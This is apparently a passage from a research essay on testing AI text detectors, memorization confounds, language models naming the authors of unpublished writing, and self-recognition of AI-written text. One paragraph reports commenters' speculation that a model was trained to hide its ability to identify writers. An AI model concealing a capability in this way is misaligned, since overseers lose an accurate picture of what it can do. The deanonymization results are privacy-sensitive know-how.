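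If only a fifth of the texts were in the training data, the same threshold would leave a gap of about 1 point. A tester who knows the error rates can correct for them, here by dividing 1.6 by 0.26 (0.63 − 0.37), but this also multiplies the margin of error by nearly four. Two hundred texts of known status are therefore more useful than a few thousand whose status is uncertain.

The correction also assumes that the labeling errors have nothing to do with the detector's verdicts. For a likelihood-based detector, this is false.

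### Why sorting by probability is circular

Suppose none of 1,000 human texts were in a model's training data. A tester labels the 500 texts with the lowest perplexity "seen" and runs a detector that flags the 50 with the lowest perplexity. All 50 are in the "seen" group, so the detector flags 10% of the "seen" texts and none of the others. The tester would report a strong effect of familiarity when there was none, because the labels and the detector both depend on perplexity.

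The circularity remains even if the two formulas differ, for example if the tester sorts texts by Min-K% and then tests Binoculars. Both scores still depend on the probability the model assigns to the text. Koike and colleagues, and Naseh and Mireshghallah, found that such scores respond to AI writing as well as to exposure. Using only the texts with the most extreme scores would normally make the labels more reliable, but here it makes the circularity worse.

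Sorting texts by probability can also create groups that differ in date or type. When Arunkumar and colleagues scored Federal Reserve documents with Min-K%, the scores mostly reflected a document's period and whether it was a statement or minutes. Among documents of the same type from the same year, the scores didn't separate those that were in OLMo 2's training data from those that weren't. A tester who relied on the scores would have mistaken differences in period or type for an effect of familiarity.

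The labels should therefore come from something other than the model's probabilities, such as a corpus search, a publication date or random insertion. A tester who has already sorted the texts by probability can check the result by rerunning the detector with a scoring model older than all the texts. If the gap between the two groups stays about the same, it probably comes from predictable wording and not from memory.

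### Paraphrasing the human texts

An easier test is to have a language model reword each human text, so that the scoring model hasn't memorized the exact wording, and compare the detector's results on the two versions. If the detector flags the original Constitution but not the reworded version, memorization seems a likely cause. But rewording also makes the text partly machine-written, which could itself change the result.

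The added machine wording can have a much larger effect than the familiarity that the rewriting was supposed to remove. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested detectors on human and AI texts machine-translated into another language and back. RADAR, a trained detector, wrongly flagged 37% of the translated human documents. Across the detectors in the study, the thresholds flagged only about 1% of untranslated human documents. RADAR's AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956 when only the AI texts were translated, but fell to 0.554 when the human texts were translated too.

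Prompted detectors react similarly. In the benchmarks of Desai and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol labeled the prose AI-written in 1% of the fully human texts, but in 83% of the texts that expressed a person's ideas but had been written, reworded or polished by a model. The benchmarks count the AI-written label as correct for all the texts in the second group, even though the lightest edits changed only about 2% of the words. By that standard, a paraphrased text can't serve as a human comparison text.

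Paraphrasing can still serve as a control if the tester rewords seen and unseen texts in the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the detector flags 8% of the seen originals and 2% of the unseen ones, but 30% of both groups after rewording. The machine wording raised both shares, but the 6-point gap disappeared, which suggests that the gap came from the exact wording of the originals and not from a difference in topic. If the gap had remained, a poor match between the groups would be a more likely cause. The check fails if the detector flags nearly all the reworded texts, because any difference between the groups would then be hidden.

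Thoroughly paraphrasing a text keeps a model from relying on memory of its wording, but not on memory of its content. Wei and colleagues trained models on machine-written paraphrases of invented biographies, several for each, and the models could still supply the personal details when asked in a new form. With many repetitions, the larger model recalled details from a name alone better when trained on paraphrases than when trained on exact copies. A prompted detector might likewise recognize a reworded story.

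Human-written alternatives avoid the machine wording. Wei and colleagues also took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, such as two versions of a headline, and randomly chose one of each pair to put into the training data. They then checked whether the model gave the higher probability to the version it had seen. For longer texts, a tester could use two human translations of the same novel, only one of which is in the training data. The story is the same in both, so any difference in the verdicts would have to come from the model remembering one translation or from the translators writing differently. Scoring both with a model that has seen neither would show how much of the difference comes from the translators' styles.

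## Telling knowledge of a writer from memory of a text

A new short story can't be in a model's pretraining data, but the author's earlier stories may well be. In September 2026, the New Yorker published a story by Joyce Carol Oates. Claude Fable 5.2, whose pretraining data ends in June, named her as the author with 93% confidence.

Whether familiarity with a writer counts as real discrimination depends on the test. If the model has to name the author, knowing the writer is what the test is meant to measure. In AI text detection, recognizing Oates will also help the model classify her next story, but not an essay by an unknown student, and a good chatbot imitation of her might fool it. In a self-recognition test, recognizing the writer lets the model rule itself out as the author without knowing its own style.

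### Naming the authors of unpublished texts

Desai and colleagues used 18,677 texts to test how well models know human writers. Each text was either private or newer than the release of Opus 5.5. Given one text, the model had to name its author without web access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Guessing would almost never produce the right name.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
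|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews, never public | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% |
| Reviews from six researchers' own files | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% |
| New papers on language processing | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% |
| New stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% |
| New Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% |
| New public peer reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% |

Names generally had to match exactly, apart from titles, accents and punctuation. For Reddit, the model had to give the username, and for papers, naming any coauthor was enough. The looser rule for the ICML reviews also accepted abbreviated first names and missing or extra middle names. With exact matching, Fable 5.2's 55.5% falls to 50.2%.

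Both models scored highest on the two private collections. They can't have memorized who wrote those reviews, so they must have learned about the reviewers from other sources, presumably their published papers.

A model may also have knowledge of a writer it fails to name. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on ICML's public list of reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers weren't on the list.

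### Topic, citations and style

A model can name an author correctly without knowing the author's style, for example when a reviewer cites their own papers. Only 106 of the 1,559 public reviews contained such citations, but Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of them, compared with 17% of the others. Those 106 reviews were 7% of the total but accounted for about a quarter of its correct answers.

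A paper's topic can also reveal its author. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the topic of 34 new papers and asked it to name two people who work on the problem. It named an author of 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and of 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it named an author of 76%. The gap between 53% and 76% doesn't measure style, because the abstract is already the authors' own prose and the full text adds citations and other content.

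For reviews, the comparison is cleaner because the reviewer didn't write the paper's abstract. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 28% of 789 reviews when given the review, and for 2% when given the title and abstract of the reviewed paper. Topic therefore explains little of the 28%, but a review also contains other personal information. One reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* mentioned being primarily a wellbeing researcher, and Fable 5.2 cited this and the British spelling.

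Rewording the texts gives a rough idea of how much identification depends on style. When Gemini 4 Argon rewrote them to hide the author's style while keeping the content, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to 16% on the six researchers' reviews, but only from 35% to 31% on the papers. Opus 5.5 seems to identify papers' authors mainly by content and reviewers largely by wording. The rewriting may exaggerate the role of wording, though, because it adds a chatbot's style as well as removing the author's.

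Writers who tested models on themselves offer weaker evidence, but they could choose topics not associated with them. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It also named her from a school progress report and from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) reports that Claude named him from two new paragraphs about a grappling move, although he is a minor blogger who had hardly mentioned the sport online.

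Style seems the most likely explanation, but Piper's other trials give some reason for caution. Claude couldn't identify friends of hers who publish little. For a text by one of them, it guessed Piper and another member of the same group. It may therefore sometimes recognize the style of a social circle and name its best-known members. The reasons Claude gave don't help settle this, since Piper thought many of them were nonsense.

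Models can also use what they know about a writer to produce imitations. Given only a username and a subreddit, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users. It later attributed at least one imitation to the intended user for 45% of the accounts that it both rated as familiar and had identified from real comments. It did so for none of the accounts that it neither rated as familiar nor had identified. A detector that labels a text human because it recognizes the writer could mislabel such imitations as human.

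### Asking a model whom it knows

Desai and colleagues gave the model only a name or username, asked it to rate its familiarity with the person from 0 to 3, and averaged the ratings from two separate calls. Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of the stories by people it rated very familiar, 20% of those by people it rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by people it rated unfamiliar. Across all kinds of text, it named fewer than 2% of the writers it rated completely unfamiliar.

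The rating also did better than outside measures of exposure. On Reddit, it separated the accounts Opus 5.5 could identify from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for how much the user had posted in the past year. For the ICML reviewers, the best outside measure was how often a name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in Dolma, an open training corpus, but that frequency had a correlation of only 0.31 with Fable 5.2's accuracy.

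A model's rating of how well it knows a writer might only be an estimate of how well known the writer is, rather than evidence of self-knowledge, even when the model's later answers confirm the rating. Gemini 4 Argon's ratings of the story authors predicted Opus 5.5's success exactly as well as Opus 5.5's own did. With either set of ratings, Opus 5.5 named the author of 40 of the 71 stories by writers rated familiar and 1 of the 135 by writers rated unfamiliar. At least for these stories, Opus 5.5 had no better access to its own knowledge than Gemini 4 Argon had.

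On Reddit, fame is a less convincing explanation. Among accounts with similar activity, Opus 5.5 identified 17% to 56% of those it rated familiar and at most 14% of the rest. Argon's ratings of the same accounts would help show whether this difference reflects self-knowledge.

The source of the rating matters little for screening human comparison texts. Getting a rating takes two short questions per writer and no access to the training data. About 90% of Opus 5.5's correct answers were for writers it rated 1.5 or higher, who wrote 45% of the texts. A tester could therefore drop those texts and keep the other 55%, which would remove most of the cases in which the model knows the writer well enough to name them.

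A better use is to keep all the texts and compare groups. The rating describes the person and not the text, so the tester also needs the publication date:

| | Published before the training cutoff | Published after the model's release |
|---|---|---|
| Writer rated familiar | the model may know both writer and text | the model may know the writer only |
| Writer rated unfamiliar | the model may know the text only | the model probably knows neither |

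If a prompted detector wrongly flags 1% of new texts by familiar writers and 5% of new texts by unfamiliar ones, the detector's knowledge of the writers may explain the gap. Better editing may also explain it, since well-known writers tend to have editors, so the two groups should also be matched by type of publication. Desai and colleagues showed that the rating predicts which writers a model can name, but a separate test is needed to find out whether it also predicts a detector's false positives.

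A model can know a writer even if it gives a low familiarity rating. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer in 6 of 16 reviews for Nature journals whose writers it had rated below 1.5. More reasoning can also improve accuracy. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest, although this group had only about 19 accounts. On very familiar accounts, its accuracy stayed near 90% at every setting. A test at low effort can therefore miss knowledge that the model would use at higher effort, so the tester should keep the setting fixed and report it.

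Models may also decline to use what they know. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers ran it through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the ordinary developer interface. In a follow-up, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, Stevens found that Opus 4.8 refused more often than Opus 4.7 and never named him when it did guess. Commenters disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained the model to hide its ability to identify writers or the ability had declined. When a model declines to answer, a tester should count the writer as unresolved, not as unknown to the model, as with failed completion tests.

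### When the writer is an AI model

Models also identify some AI writers much more accurately than others. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 labs write 2,542 stories, news articles and op-eds, then asked five models who wrote each one. For texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Fable 5.2 named the right lab 99.8% of the time, and Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon about 98%. For texts from the other eight labs, these three models were right 12% to 35% of the time.

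The high figures partly reflect Fable 5.2's tendency to name the big labs. When it answered "Anthropic", it was right only 51% of the time. It attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to Claude. US agencies have reported that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from a Claude model, so Fable 5.2 may have correctly detected Claude's style in those texts.

Naming the exact model was much harder. Opus 5.5 named the right one for about half of the texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but for none of those from the 24 released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same lab instead. Desai and colleagues attribute this to how long each model's writing has been public.

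But a model also can't give a name it has never learned. Opus 5.5 might be able to distinguish a new model's style from its predecessor's but have learned only the predecessor's name. A fairer test would have it group texts by writer without naming the writers.

Self-recognition poses a problem because a model's pretraining ends before the finished model has written anything. The AI writing in its pretraining data therefore comes from other models, including older ones from the same lab. If pretraining were its only source of knowledge, it should recognize those models' writing more easily than its own. The table shows how often three of the models named the right lab for their own texts and for texts by older models from the same lab.

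| Model | Its own texts | Texts by older models from its lab |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84% | 99% to 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 93% to 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 71% | 68% to 96% |

Each percentage is based on about 75 texts, so small differences could be chance. But none of the three models was clearly better on its own writing, and Opus 5.5 was clearly worse. Opus 5.5 attributed Argon's texts to Google more often than Argon did (99% versus 87%), and Sol's texts to OpenAI more often than Sol did (95% versus 71%). However, the models were asked who wrote a text, not whether they wrote it themselves, and a model could recognize its own style without connecting it to its lab's name.

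### What post-training might add

The opposing view is that a model learns to recognize its own style after pretraining. Ackerman and Panickssery proposed this to explain why Llama 3's chat model passed their test but its base model didn't. If they are right, a new model could recognize its own writing even though none of it was in the pretraining data.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found more direct evidence by measuring entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next word. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

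They also tested OLMo 3 32B at successive stages of its training. The base model showed essentially no difference between its own texts and those of other models. The difference appeared after the model was trained on example answers, but only when the text was formatted as the assistant's turn in a chat. It appeared in every format after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning widened it further.

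This supports the view that post-training matters, but it doesn't quite fit the idea that a model learns from its own outputs, because the first two stages use prepared texts, not answers the model writes as it trains. Those stages may just make the model very confident in the style they teach. Low entropy also isn't the same as knowing who wrote a text, and a model might not use it to judge authorship.

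Another experiment supports the idea that chat models recognize the style of an AI assistant more than their own. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries, and was similarly confident that it had written its base model's. It gave 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian, but only 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate.

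The same experiment included famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence. These were very predictable to Llama, but it gave a probability near zero that it had written them. Strong memorization therefore doesn't seem to make this model falsely claim authorship. The evidence is limited because the Declaration is so unlike a news summary that genre alone could explain the low probability. Memorized BBC summaries would be a better test.

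Post-training doesn't automatically teach a model to use every difference between its writing and that of others. *Style, Not Self* (2026) reports that a simple trained classifier could separate GPT-5's code from other models' code with 93% to 96% accuracy, even after the researchers standardized the code. No model judging without special training scored above 58% on those pairs. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning can substantially improve self-recognition, so models can learn to use such differences.

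A test could compare the two explanations by showing a new model pairs of texts written from the same prompt, one by the model itself and one by its predecessor. If the model's knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, it should tend to identify the predecessor's text as its own. If the knowledge comes mainly from post-training, it should tend to choose the text it wrote. A score near 50% would be harder to interpret, since labs may train successive models toward much the same style.
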